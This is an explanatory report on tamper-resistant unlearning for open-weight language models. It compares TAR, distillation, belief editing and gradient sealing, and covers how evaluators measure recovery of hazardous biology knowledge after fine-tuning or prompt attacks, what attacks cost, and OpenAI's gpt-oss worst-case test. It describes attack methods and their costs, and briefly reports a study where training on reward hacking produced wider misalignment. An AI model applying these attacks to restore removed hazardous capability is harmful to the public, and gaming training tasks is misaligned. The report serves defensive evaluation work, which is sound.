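Zhang and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Ant Group, who had no part in developing RMU, tested it and five other methods on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They tried to recover the removed answers without changing the models' weights. For the other five methods, they recovered between 40% and 65% of the hazardous biology answers that had seemed lost. RMU held up better on the less dangerous material, where they recovered 10% of the answers about news stories and 14% of those about the Harry Potter books.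 Some of the recovered biology answers may be lucky guesses, since the questions have four options. Even so, these models had kept much of the knowledge they appeared to have lost.

### Training against a simulated attacker

Ordinary unlearning measures the forget loss on the model before anyone tampers with it. Open-weight developers care more about the model after tampering, and Tamirisa and colleagues designed their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), for that case.

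TAR begins with a model that has already been through some form of unlearning, which need not be robust. Training then proceeds in rounds, each with an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the developer copies the model and plays the attacker, fine-tuning the copy on hazardous text for 64 steps. In the outer loop, the developer measures how much hazardous knowledge the attacked copy has regained, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. The next round begins from the adjusted weights, with another attack. As a formula, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

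λ_TR × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ).

Here attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, L_TR is a forget loss calculated on that model, and the average is over the simulated attacks. The retain loss is calculated on the unattacked model, which ordinary users will run. For biology, the team weighted the tamper-resistance loss four times as heavily as the retain loss.

The outer loop is the difficult part because the developer would have to trace a change in the starting weights through all 64 steps of an attack to work out exactly how it alters the result. TAR instead finds the adjustment that would help the attacked copy and applies it directly to the original. This approximation is crude, but it makes the method feasible for a model with billions of weights.

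The choice of forget loss also mattered. Earlier researchers had tried to maximize the attacker's prediction error. When Tamirisa and colleagues did this, the model learned to make the error rise sharply in the first few steps of an attack, but the simulated attacker then recovered. They had more success with a loss that rewards uncertainty, meaning predictions spread evenly over the possible next tokens, and the attacker eventually made little progress at any of the 64 steps.

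The team ran 750 rounds. At one 64-step attack per round, that would be 48,000 simulated attack steps, though they used a shortcut to reduce the work. TAR therefore takes far more compute than RMU but still much less than pretraining. The results for Llama 3 8B follow, with scores after attack averaged over 26 attacks for biology and 24 for the other two subjects.

| | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
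|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge, original model | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| With TAR | 28.1% | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| With TAR, after attack | 35.2% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| With RMU, after attack | 64.9% | 46.0% | 42.2% |
| General knowledge, original model | 67.3% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| General knowledge with TAR | 54.7% | 56.5% | 60.7% |

TAR kept scores on hazardous knowledge close to random guessing in tests where RMU lost nearly all its effect, but it lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points. Few developers would accept that loss voluntarily, because users can download a rival's model that has no such safeguard and performs better.

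The averages also make the defence look stronger than it is. Suppose 25 attacks leave a model at 30% and one restores it to 70%. The average is about 31.5%, but an attacker needs only the one that works. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR held up less consistently against some kinds of fine-tuning that differed from those used in its training. They had also added some of their test attacks after these broke earlier versions of the method, so those attacks were not new when they tested the final version.

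Most of the attacks used to test TAR ran for 500 steps, compared with 10,000 in *Deep Ignorance*, and outside researchers have since weakened the claim that TAR is robust. TAR was also less effective at preserving refusals than at restricting knowledge. After tampering, a version meant to preserve refusals still complied with 63.9% of harmful requests, against 72.5% for the ordinary model. Its conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3. These results are some reason to focus tamper-resistant training on knowledge rather than refusals.

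### Distillation after unlearning

Lee and colleagues tested whether an unlearned model would be safe if its behaviour were perfect. They trained a small model of 100 million parameters on English and Korean, with Korean standing in for the harmful capability, and a second model, the oracle, on English only. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to imitate the oracle until the two gave nearly identical outputs on both Korean and English text.

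All three models behaved alike before they were trained on Korean. When the team trained the imitator and the oracle on Korean for up to 500 steps, the imitator learned it much faster. The third model, which had started from random weights and imitated the oracle in the same way, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The first imitator learned faster because it had started from weights that already contained knowledge of Korean.

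This explains why many unlearning methods hide more knowledge than they remove. Fine-tuning stops once the outputs are right, and the easiest way to get them right is often a small change that blocks the knowledge but leaves it in place. An attacker then only has to reverse that change. A randomly initialised network starts with no knowledge to block and learns only what its teacher's outputs convey. If those outputs show no knowledge of Korean, the network learns very little Korean from them.

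In practice, the developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method to the model, then uses distillation to train a new model of the same design on the outputs of the unlearned one, called the teacher. In tests on Korean and on arithmetic, where multiplication and division were the unwanted skills, the new models relearned what had been removed much more slowly than their teachers did, and in some cases almost as slowly as models trained on perfectly filtered data. Distillation worked less well when the teacher was poor. In arithmetic, unlearning with RMU left the teacher with 62% accuracy on the skills it should have kept and 6.8% on those it should have lost, and distilling from it gave weaker results than distilling from a better teacher.

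Training a fresh copy costs about as much as training a model, so Lee and colleagues also devised a partial reset, which they call UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights in a controlled way and then repairs the model by distillation:

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × random number.

At α = 0 nothing changes, and when α and β are both 1 the network is random. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, an old weight of 0.50 and a random number of −0.20 give a new weight of 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × (−0.20) = 0.188, a little over a third of the old one. More damage leaves less for an attacker to revive but takes longer to repair.

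At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the computation. The developer had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data. For the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier EU example, 60–80% of the retraining computation would cost between €16 million and €21 million. Screening the data costs a tiny fraction of that, so a developer who has yet to train a model is better off filtering first. UNDO makes more sense for a developer who already has a trained model, especially one who was going to distil it anyway to get a cheaper product, because unlearning before distillation then adds little to the cost.

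Lee and colleagues reported these figures themselves. They also report that UNDO made unlearning more robust on WMDP, but the match with perfect filtering comes from the language and arithmetic tasks, which are unusually favourable. Korean made up half of the model's training data and separates easily from English, whereas hazardous virology is a very small part of a model's knowledge and overlaps with ordinary biology. A teacher model that still answers questions about ordinary biology well may pass on much of what a student model needs to relearn hazardous virology.

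*DUET* (2026) also uses distillation, but its teacher is a model that has only been prompted to withhold a subject. On questions about Harry Potter, the prompted teacher scored 4.5%, but an adversarial prompt raised its score to 37.6%, close to the original model's 40%. The student scored 6.0%, and 7.3% under the same attack. Distillation thus made the safeguard much harder to undo with a prompt. The experiment did not test resistance to fine-tuning, which is where Lee and colleagues' two imitators differed.

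### Teaching false beliefs

A developer could also try to replace hazardous knowledge with convincing errors. If a model has learned a false version of a dangerous procedure, a user who gets past its refusals receives instructions that do not work. Researchers call this belief editing, and they say a model believes a statement if it treats the statement like facts it learned in pretraining.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested the leading technique, synthetic document fine-tuning, on 24 harmless falsehoods, such as the claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. For each falsehood, they first wrote a detailed description of a world in which it is true. A language model then listed kinds of documents that might exist in that world, from textbooks to news articles, proposed ideas for each kind, and wrote and revised the documents. The team fine-tuned Llama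 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages and a special marker at the start of each document, the model kept bringing up the false claim in unrelated conversations.

The technique worked well. The edited model used the false baking temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven and when it estimated a bakery's maintenance budget. It usually repeated its errors even after the researchers told it that it had learned something false, or after another model disputed its answers over four turns. A model given the false claim in a prompt instead dropped it under this kind of pressure. Editing selected weights directly often changed one consequence of a fact without changing the others.

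How well a false claim held depended heavily on its plausibility. Claims about recent events and subtle technical errors tended to hold, but the model's acceptance of an inverse cube law of gravity was easily undone because the law contradicted too much of what the model had learned. A false step in a laboratory procedure might count as a subtle error. But a capable model that keeps its ordinary chemistry and biology could detect the false step, and if a developer made the errors subtle enough to go undetected, most of the procedure might still be correct.

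Slocum and colleagues measured how deeply false beliefs were embedded in the model but expressly did not study attackers trying to extract the truth, so their results don't show what happens when somebody fine-tunes an open-weight model on accurate text. The most relevant test on hazardous knowledge is still the experiment in *Deep Ignorance*, where training on false biology often backfired.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It used the same document-writing process to train the same 70-billion-parameter model on about 200 million tokens that presented reward hacking, or gaming the scoring of training tasks, as compatible with good behaviour. This was meant to let the model learn to game its tasks without becoming misaligned more generally, but the training did not prevent the wider misalignment.

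The technique also has to cover every fact the developer wants to falsify. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which follows a similar recipe, used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens, for each claim. By the usual rule of thumb, training a 70-billion-parameter model on that many tokens takes about 8 × 10^18 FLOP, which is little compute for one claim but adds up over hundreds. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a way to handle many claims with one fine-tuning run, which teaches the model to treat any false facts in its prompt as true. This method comes close to the older technique on some tests, but it doesn't help an open-weight developer, because anyone running the model can leave the false facts out of the prompt.

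Planted falsehoods may also be easy to locate. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on false facts changes its activations in ways that reveal the subject of the training. Measures to reduce these traces also affected how far the model accepted the falsehoods. Someone who finds that a developer has planted errors about a procedure learns which answers to distrust, and perhaps which subject the developer considered most dangerous. Honest users are worse off, because a biosafety officer who asks about the same subject may get a confident wrong answer where another model would have declined to answer.

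### Sealing the routes to later learning

Unlearning does not stop a model from later learning the subject it targets, even if the model never knew that subject. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, using facts about invented authors that their model had never seen. They applied the unlearning method RMU as a precaution and then trained the model on the facts. The training raised the model's score from 3.2% to 25.7% on a measure of how readily the answers could be extracted.

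The proposed remedy works on gradients. During fine-tuning, each training example produces a gradient, which determines how far and in which direction every weight moves. In the Llama and Qwen models that the team used, part of the gradient passes through units called gates. Each gate receives a number u, and the slope of its response at u determines how much of that part gets through. The slope is 0.5 at u = 0 but only about −0.012 at u = −6, so the same example would move the weights behind the gate about one-fortieth as far at u = −6.

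Gradient sealing takes three steps. The developer briefly trains a disposable copy of the model on hazardous text and notes which gates receive higher numbers as a result, since these are probably the ones that learning the subject would use. The developer then discards the copy. Finally, the developer returns to the original weights and trains them with a forget loss, a retain loss and an additional seal loss, which pushes the chosen gates into the flat region:

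seal loss = average of max(0, u − τ)² over the chosen gates.

The threshold τ marks the start of the flat region. If τ were −6, a gate at −2 would add 4² = 16, and a gate at −7 would add nothing. The method uses only ordinary training updates, so it doesn't need the repeated simulated attacks that TAR uses.

The results are modest. On WMDP, the team used half of the hazardous documents for the defence and attacked by fine-tuning Zephyr 7B on the other half. After 125 attack updates, the sealed model scored 34.1% on biology, against 34.8% with RMU and 65.4% with no defence. In cybersecurity it scored 30.2%, compared with 31.1% for the best alternative. RMU did slightly better on the other two biology measures, including the highest score an attacker could reach while keeping the model useful.

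Results on the invented-author tests were more mixed. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, sealing cut the attacker's best usable score from 50.1% to 27.9%. For the largest model, Qwen3.5 9B, sealing gave almost no protection when the attacker trained on different facts from the defender. The sealed model reached 92.9% midway through the attack, compared with 90.9% for the undefended one. When both sides used the same facts, sealing held the score to 45.1%. The result with different facts is more relevant to real developers, because they cannot expect to guess an attacker's training text.

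Sealing also closed the gates only partly. In the model the team examined, it reduced their average slope by about 24% on the forbidden subject and 11% on harmless text. That may be why sealed models could still learn harmless material. After brief training on economics text, three sealed models predicted new economics text about as well as unsealed ones.

The team was testing its own method, gradient sealing, but its results also provide an independent test of RMU. After the attack, the RMU model scored 34.8% on hazardous biology in this study, compared with 64.9% in the TAR study by Tamirisa and colleagues. These results may not conflict, because the studies used different models and attacks of different lengths. The WMDP attack in the gradient-sealing study ran for at most 150 updates, while most of those in the TAR study ran for 500. An official can conclude very little from the lower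 figure unless the developer also reports the length of the attack.

### The methods compared

The table includes filtering for comparison. "Independent" means that the researchers who ran the test did not develop the method.

| Method | Access needed | Computation | Side effects | Strongest independent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | All pretraining data, before training starts | Under 1% of training for the filter; a full new run if the model already exists | Loses some harmless documents; little measured loss of general ability | Rathi and Radford: undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as much fine-tuning as undoing RMU, and undoing token removal 13 times as much, on medical text |
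| RMU | Weights, a forget set and general text | Very low; 80 updates in the gradient-sealing study | Loses neighbouring subjects such as virology; general knowledge falls by one to four points | 34.8% on hazardous biology after a short attack, against 65.4% undefended, in the 2026 tests by Li and colleagues |
| TAR | Weights, a forget set, general text and a range of simulated attacks | High for fine-tuning: 750 rounds with 64-step attacks | General knowledge falls by about 11 points | Outside tests have undercut the robustness claim |
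| Distillation after unlearning | Weights, a small forget set and a large body of unlabelled text | 60–80% of retraining at the strongest setting | Inherits any damage from the unlearning step | Figures come from Lee and colleagues, who developed it |
| Belief editing | Weights and a language model to write documents | About 20 million tokens for each false claim | Wrong answers for honest users; traces that reveal the subject | O'Brien and colleagues: false biology documents often raised filtered models' hazardous-biology scores |
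| Gradient sealing | Weights, a forget set and general text | Low: a short trial run on a copy, then brief fine-tuning | Harmless learning largely intact in three small models | Figures come from Li and colleagues, who developed it in 2026 |

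## Testing whether the removal survives modification

A score after an attack is hard to interpret without a description of the attack, as the two very different scores for RMU showed. Evaluators therefore need to decide who the attacker is and what resources the attacker has before they test the model.

### The procedure

The evaluator first chooses a misuse actor, such as a lone extremist who rents one chip, or a funded group with a biologist and a machine-learning engineer. Under Appendix 3.2 of the EU's Code, evaluators should match whatever that actor could do. The evaluator then sets limits on training text, computation and skilled labour according to what the actor could obtain, and attacks the model within those limits.

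*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares such a budget to the rating of a household safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. It does not cover an hour's work with better tools. Developers could describe tamper resistance in the same way.

Within the budget, the evaluator tampers with a copy of the model and repeats the test that originally showed the removal had worked. The highest score counts, because a real attacker would keep the best version. The evaluator also has to check the copy's general ability, since a model that regains its knowledge of virology but can no longer write coherently is of little use. The evaluator then repeats the attack with different random choices and tries other kinds of tampering, such as fine-tuning on harmless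 text, interfering with the model's activations or deleting some of its weights.

One number summarises how much of the capability came back:

recovered fraction = (tampered − removed) / (original − removed)

Suppose a model scores 64 on a test of hazardous biology, 31 after unlearning and 58 after tampering. Unlearning removed 33 points and tampering restored 27, so the recovered fraction is 27/33, or 82%.

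An evaluator should publish all three scores along with the fraction. A second developer might start with a more knowledgeable model that scores 90, reduce it to 30 and find that tampering raises it to 54. The recovered fraction is only 40%, but a developer with a release limit of 50, like the one in the earlier EU example, would have to withhold both models. The fraction is also unreliable when removal changed the score by only a few points, because ordinary noise in the test can then change the fraction greatly. For a filtered model, the "original" score has to come from an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data.

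Part of a rise in score may come from new learning. If the attack text contains the answers, even a model that never knew the subject will improve. The evaluator can estimate this effect by giving the same training to a model that lacks the knowledge. If that model's score rises from 31 to 40, about nine of the 27 points in the first example probably came from the attack text.

### Whether unlearning removes information

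An evaluator can also avoid the problem by testing only facts that the attack text does not contain. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) collected facts that cannot be inferred from one another, such as the years of major twentieth-century events. They had Llama 3 8B unlearn all of them, fine-tuned it on 628 and asked about the other 157. Learning the date of one event should not help with the date of another, so if the model's answers on the second group improve a great deal, the knowledge must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

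Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods: RMU, reversed training on the forget set, and training on wrong answers. The facts to be removed included a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. For each method, they chose settings that lowered the model's accuracy on material it was supposed to keep by no more than 5%. After fine-tuning, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%, fine-tuning still restored much of the supposedly lost knowledge.

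Deeb and Roger's 88% is the unlearned model's score after fine-tuning divided by the original model's score after the same fine-tuning. They do not subtract the score expected from guessing, so the 88% is not the fraction of knowledge recovered. If the original scores 64% on questions with four options, a rate of 88% means a score of about 56%. The unlearned model then has 80% of the original's advantage over guessing, which is still most of the knowledge.

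The result was different for facts the model had learned recently. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on random birthdays for invented people, then applied the same three methods. RMU still hid more than it removed, but the recovery rate was below 35% for the other two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuned knowledge is more superficial and easier to erase. A developer who tests unlearning on invented facts may therefore overestimate how well it works on knowledge from pretraining, the source of most hazardous knowledge.

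A high score in this test is strong evidence that the knowledge survived, but a low one does not prove that it is gone. Each fact might be hidden separately in the model, so that recovering some would not recover the rest. The test also needs facts that are independent of one another. Deeb and Roger say it cannot cover a capability such as programming, where practice on one problem helps with the next, and the same difficulty rules out much of offensive cybersecurity.

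### Eight unlearning methods against eleven attacks

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of unlearning methods. It tested 65 versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, made using eight methods for unlearning hazardous biology, and subjected each version to five prompt-based attacks and six kinds of tampering. The table shows five of the methods. RepNoise pushes a model's activations on harmful text towards random noise, and ELM is another method for erasing knowledge of a subject. The recovered fractions in the table are calculated from the published scores.

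| | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Recovered fraction under tampering | Conversation score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 75% | 71% | – | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 70% | 6.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 91% | 7.6 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 88% | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 102% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 19% | 1.2 |

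The original model scored 70% before any attack. ELM's fraction exceeds 100% because the attack left the model slightly above that score.

Circuit breaking shows why prompting is a poor test for an open-weight release. No prompt attack raised the model's score by more than two points, so an evaluator with access only to an API might have concluded that the knowledge was gone, but tampering restored nine-tenths of it. TAR resisted tampering far better than the other methods, but the TAR models often struggled to write fluent text. Their conversation score suggests much more damage than the loss of about 11 points in general knowledge that TAR's developers reported, and Che and colleagues consider robustness in such a damaged model unremarkable.

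The fine-tuning attacks were also small, with at most 128 examples and 16 steps each, and an amateur could run far larger ones. Even so, a single step raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

Developers of closed models can use these tests too, because tampering with a model gives a cautious estimate of what some future prompt might extract from it. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed private prompt attacks that most of the researchers had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60 models. The pattern may not hold for other models, since all 65 derive from the same 8-billion-parameter original.

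Evaluators may not need to run every known attack. Three underlying patterns explained 89% of the variation in how well the eleven attacks worked, which suggests that many of them exploit the same weaknesses. However, different versions of fine-tuning on hazardous text produced quite different results, so an evaluator with limited time should try several of them.

### Why outside testers report lower figures

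Developers of safeguards often report that their models resist thousands or tens of thousands of examples of adversarial fine-tuning. According to Casper and colleagues, the best result that outside testers have confirmed is resistance to only several hundred steps. Part of this apparent gap may come from the difference in units, since a step commonly uses 32 or 64 examples. At 64 examples per step, 300 steps use 19,200 examples.

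The rest of the gap between claim and result is real, since TAR's developers claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps and Qi and colleagues largely undid that resistance in 1,000. Qi and colleagues re-examined TAR and RepNoise using the developers' published models. For TAR, they mainly used the second version, as its developers had asked.

Qi and colleagues began by repeating the developers' own attacks. For RepNoise, they shuffled the training examples, which the original test had presented in a fixed order, and ran the attack five times at each of three settings. The original results fell within the range they observed, but at two settings the worst run produced a model almost as harmful as one without any safeguard. TAR's developers had reported that two of their attacks failed completely and that a third brought the biology score to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each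 of these attacks five times, the most successful run of each exceeded 60%, not far below the model's score before unlearning. An attacker could get the same result by repeating the attack a few times.

Small differences in the training software or its settings made the attacks even more reliable. The developers may have acted honestly, but they had tested only a few of a very large number of possible attacks, and some similar attacks were much more effective.

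Random variation can also distort a comparison between two safeguards. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise with the paper's own method, BECON, using a harmfulness score where lower is better. In one run, RepNoise scored 15.7 and BECON scored 27.5. In two further runs of the same attack, RepNoise scored 44.4 and 36.9, while BECON stayed at about 24.6. A developer who had stopped after the first run would have chosen RepNoise, the less reliable safeguard.

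These failures don't show in TAR's averages, and the attacks being averaged are less varied than their number suggests. In the version of the study that Qi and colleagues examined, 20 of the 28 attacks tested on biology were variations of the same fine-tuning approach.

*Deep Ignorance* reports that its filtered models withstand 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. This claim also comes from the models' own developers, but others can check it because the models are published.

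### Other ways a test can mislead

Even without tampering, a test's format can hide knowledge the model still has. TAR's first version scored about 25% on hazardous biology questions when evaluators checked only which answer letter the model gave the highest probability. The score rose above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in an ordinary chat format and read the full replies. The second version fixed this weakness, but it also responded badly to harmless biology questions.

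Fine-tuning on harmless text is another check, because such text should not restore knowledge that is gone. Qi and colleagues found that it largely restored the biology score of a model treated with TAR. They suspect that TAR works mainly by disrupting fine-tuning, which would explain why it stops some attacks and not others. With RepNoise, 100 harmless examples were enough to restore much of the model's tendency to answer harmful questions.

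Many evaluators test only fine-tuning, since that is what most tamper-resistant safeguards aim to withstand. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried simpler attacks that require no fine-tuning. These raised the attack success rate against safeguarded models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the case. The figures measure compliance with harmful requests, not expert knowledge of weapons, so they are better evidence about refusals than about removal. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate it in other ways with much less effort. Casper and colleagues add that researchers have yet to study several other modifications, including merging models and compressing their weights, as deliberate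 attacks on tamper-resistant models.

Proxy questions are another source of error, because a model might fail a multiple-choice test and still explain the same material in an essay or use it in a longer task. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that compares thirteen unlearning methods in models working as agents, criticises methods that alter a model's weights for assuming that answers to test questions are enough to show what the model still knows.

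Developers can also tune a safeguard to the test, sometimes without meaning to. If they fix each weakness that a known set of attacks reveals, the final model will do well against those attacks, but the results will no longer be evidence of how it would do against others. Private attacks, like those the UK AI Security Institute used, are one way to address this, because the people building the defences cannot prepare for them. An official could similarly ask that an outside tester keep some attacks secret until the developer has finished the safeguard.

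### What an attack costs

The computation is cheap. Fine-tuning a model of 7 billion parameters on 300 million tokens, about the scale of the heaviest attack in *Deep Ignorance*, takes

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP.

A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about 40% of an H100's peak speed, finishes in just under nine hours. At the €4 per chip-hour assumed earlier, this costs about €35. The actual attack used its chips less efficiently and took 34 chip-hours, which would cost €136. Casper and colleagues likewise estimate that an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

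The cost rises in proportion to the size of the model, so the same attack on a 100-billion-parameter model would take about 125 chip-hours, or €500. A serious attacker would also try different settings, and fifty attempts on the smaller model would cost under €2,000. A safeguard that only makes fine-tuning take ten times longer would raise that to under €20,000, which many individuals could still afford.

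Obtaining training text could be a more serious obstacle, but only if the knowledge is absent from the model rather than hidden. An attacker who wants to uncover hidden knowledge may need no hazardous text at all, as the results with harmless text show. To teach a model a subject it never learned, the attacker must find accurate documents, select the useful ones and recognise mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues expect this work to be the main obstacle, but Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether obtaining the data is a meaningful bottleneck. Nobody seems to have measured how long the work would take a novice.

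Expertise may be a weaker barrier than it appears. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues, without measurements, that a capable AI assistant could do much of the engineering, so tamper resistance would only increase the resources an attacker needs. A simpler reason to doubt the barrier is that one skilled person can restore a capability and upload the result for everyone else. An evaluator who assumes that a lone extremist must do all the work could badly underestimate what that person can obtain.

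### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss against a much stronger attacker than most academic studies assume. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who has technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They simulated this attacker by applying OpenAI's own training methods to a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b.

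Additional training reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero while largely preserving the model's general ability. The team then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it to search the web while answering expert questions, and gave it extra practice at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols because early versions did this badly. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

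They compared the results with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. For biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for dangerous capabilities in biology if it can give novices meaningful help that enables them to create known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 below High, so a model no more capable than o3 would presumably be below it too.

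In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and below it on the other three. It was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, though often by a small margin. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline. The fine-tuned version was worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 on these and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

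Fine-tuning helped much less in cybersecurity. The model's slight improvement on professional challenges was within the margin of error, and it scored below o3 on every test. Neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues blamed a lack of hacking knowledge less than general failings, such as poor time management and giving up on promising approaches. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges.

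They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase biological risk without substantially advancing what was already possible. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The study's strengths are that the team looked for the worst result within a large budget, worked with an outside organisation and published the outcome, including the finding that the released model scored zero on threat questions only because it refused to answer them. But the margin in biology was small. If gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests, the conclusion depends on whether OpenAI judged o3 correctly. OpenAI had also begun treating another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology the month before, so its products were already close to the threshold. And OpenAI chose the threshold, the comparison models and most of the tests for a product it wanted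 to release.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Their training sets were fairly small, their software tools were basic, and most of their questions were harmless proxies. They did not give the open-weight competitors the same malicious training, so the comparison would understate what those models could do and make gpt-oss look riskier. They also warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models, because a series of releases could together reach the High threshold even if each added only a little.

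OpenAI had filtered hazardous material, especially on biosecurity, out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved several sets of biology-related text. Wallace and colleagues did not try putting the filtered documents back, which is the most important omission for capability removal. They accept that this might have increased the model's capability further, and an attacker who wanted to defeat the filtering would have an obvious reason to try it. They did compare gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the halving, and found about the same performance in biology. A model can apparently learn much the same biology from half the text, so a developer who only reduces the amount of hazardous material should not expect the results that O'Brien and colleagues got by removing nearly all of it.

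### Testing toolkits and published results

Evaluators no longer have to build all of these tests from scratch. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) provides software for testing open-weight models with their safeguards in place and again after removing them. The difference between the two results shows how much of a model's apparent safety an attacker could remove. *TamperBench* (2026) combines many attacks and defences in one framework with standard test procedures, and covers accidental damage from ordinary fine-tuning as well as deliberate attacks. It measures usefulness alongside harmfulness, so a safeguard like TAR cannot score well merely by ruining the model.

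*TamperBench* mostly measures safety by whether a model complies with harmful requests. A developer who claims to have removed knowledge of pathogens would also need to test for that knowledge, because a model that complies with every request may still lack it. Casper and colleagues reviewed two toolkits of this kind and found that neither fully dealt with the sensitivity of results to settings, the variety of possible attacks, or the lack of a common unit for an attacker's effort. Some studies count tokens, while others count steps or computation. An evaluator can reduce the confusion by reporting all three, along with the price of the attack.

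Few developers had published such tests by late 2025. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families released between January and October of that year, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3. Of their developers, only OpenAI had reported a tampering evaluation, for gpt-oss. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* also notes that Meta generally did not publish numerical estimates of dangerous capabilities for its Llama models.

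The survey ended before the open-weight releases of 2026, and a developer may have run tests without describing them. An official judging a newer model should look in its technical report for a named attacker, a budget, the best score after tampering and a suitable comparison model. The official can ask the developer for anything missing. Once the weights are public, an independent tester can also run the attack without the developer's cooperation, but a bad result would then come too late to stop the release.

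## Deciding on release and documenting the decision

Before publishing a model's weights, a signatory to the EU's Code must judge from its test results that the risk is acceptable. The 100-billion-parameter model, which took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, must score 50 or less on its developer's test of hazardous biology, which is the developer's limit of 60 minus a safety margin of ten points. A signatory must confirm its Safety and Security Framework, the document that defines its risk tiers, within four weeks of notifying the European Commission about a model and at least two weeks before release. Since that notice normally comes before training, this developer will have to set its limit before it has a model to test. It can raise the limit later, but it must record how and why and give the AI Office the new version of the Framework within five business days, so officials can see whether it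 moved the limit after a bad result.

### Three results and what they permit

The table shows three sets of invented scores for this model. "Fully elicited" means that evaluators did everything they could to bring out the model's abilities. One attack is a fine-tuning run on about 300 million tokens, which costs roughly €500 for a model of this size. A budget of €25,000 therefore pays for fifty attempts with different settings.

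| | Weak model, nothing removed | Removal holds | Removal fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards, fully elicited | 43 | 72 | 72 |
| As published | 12 | 31 | 31 |
| After one attack (€500) | 40 | 38 | 63 |
| Best score in fifty attacks (€25,000) | 43 | 46 | 66 |
| Decision on the weights | Publish | Publish, if €25,000 is a fair budget | Withhold |

The weak model scores 12 only because it refuses most questions. Without its refusals it reaches 43, which is still under 50, so the developer can publish it without removing anything. The decision depends on how hard the evaluators tried to raise the score, not on any safeguard. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, describes the kind of work needed. Before an open release, Meta trains the model on the dangerous subject to estimate the most it could do. When it tests the model as an agent, Meta provides suitable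 tools and a generous token budget, and staff read the transcripts for failures that an attacker could easily fix. An official should ask whether the score had stopped rising when the evaluators stopped work.

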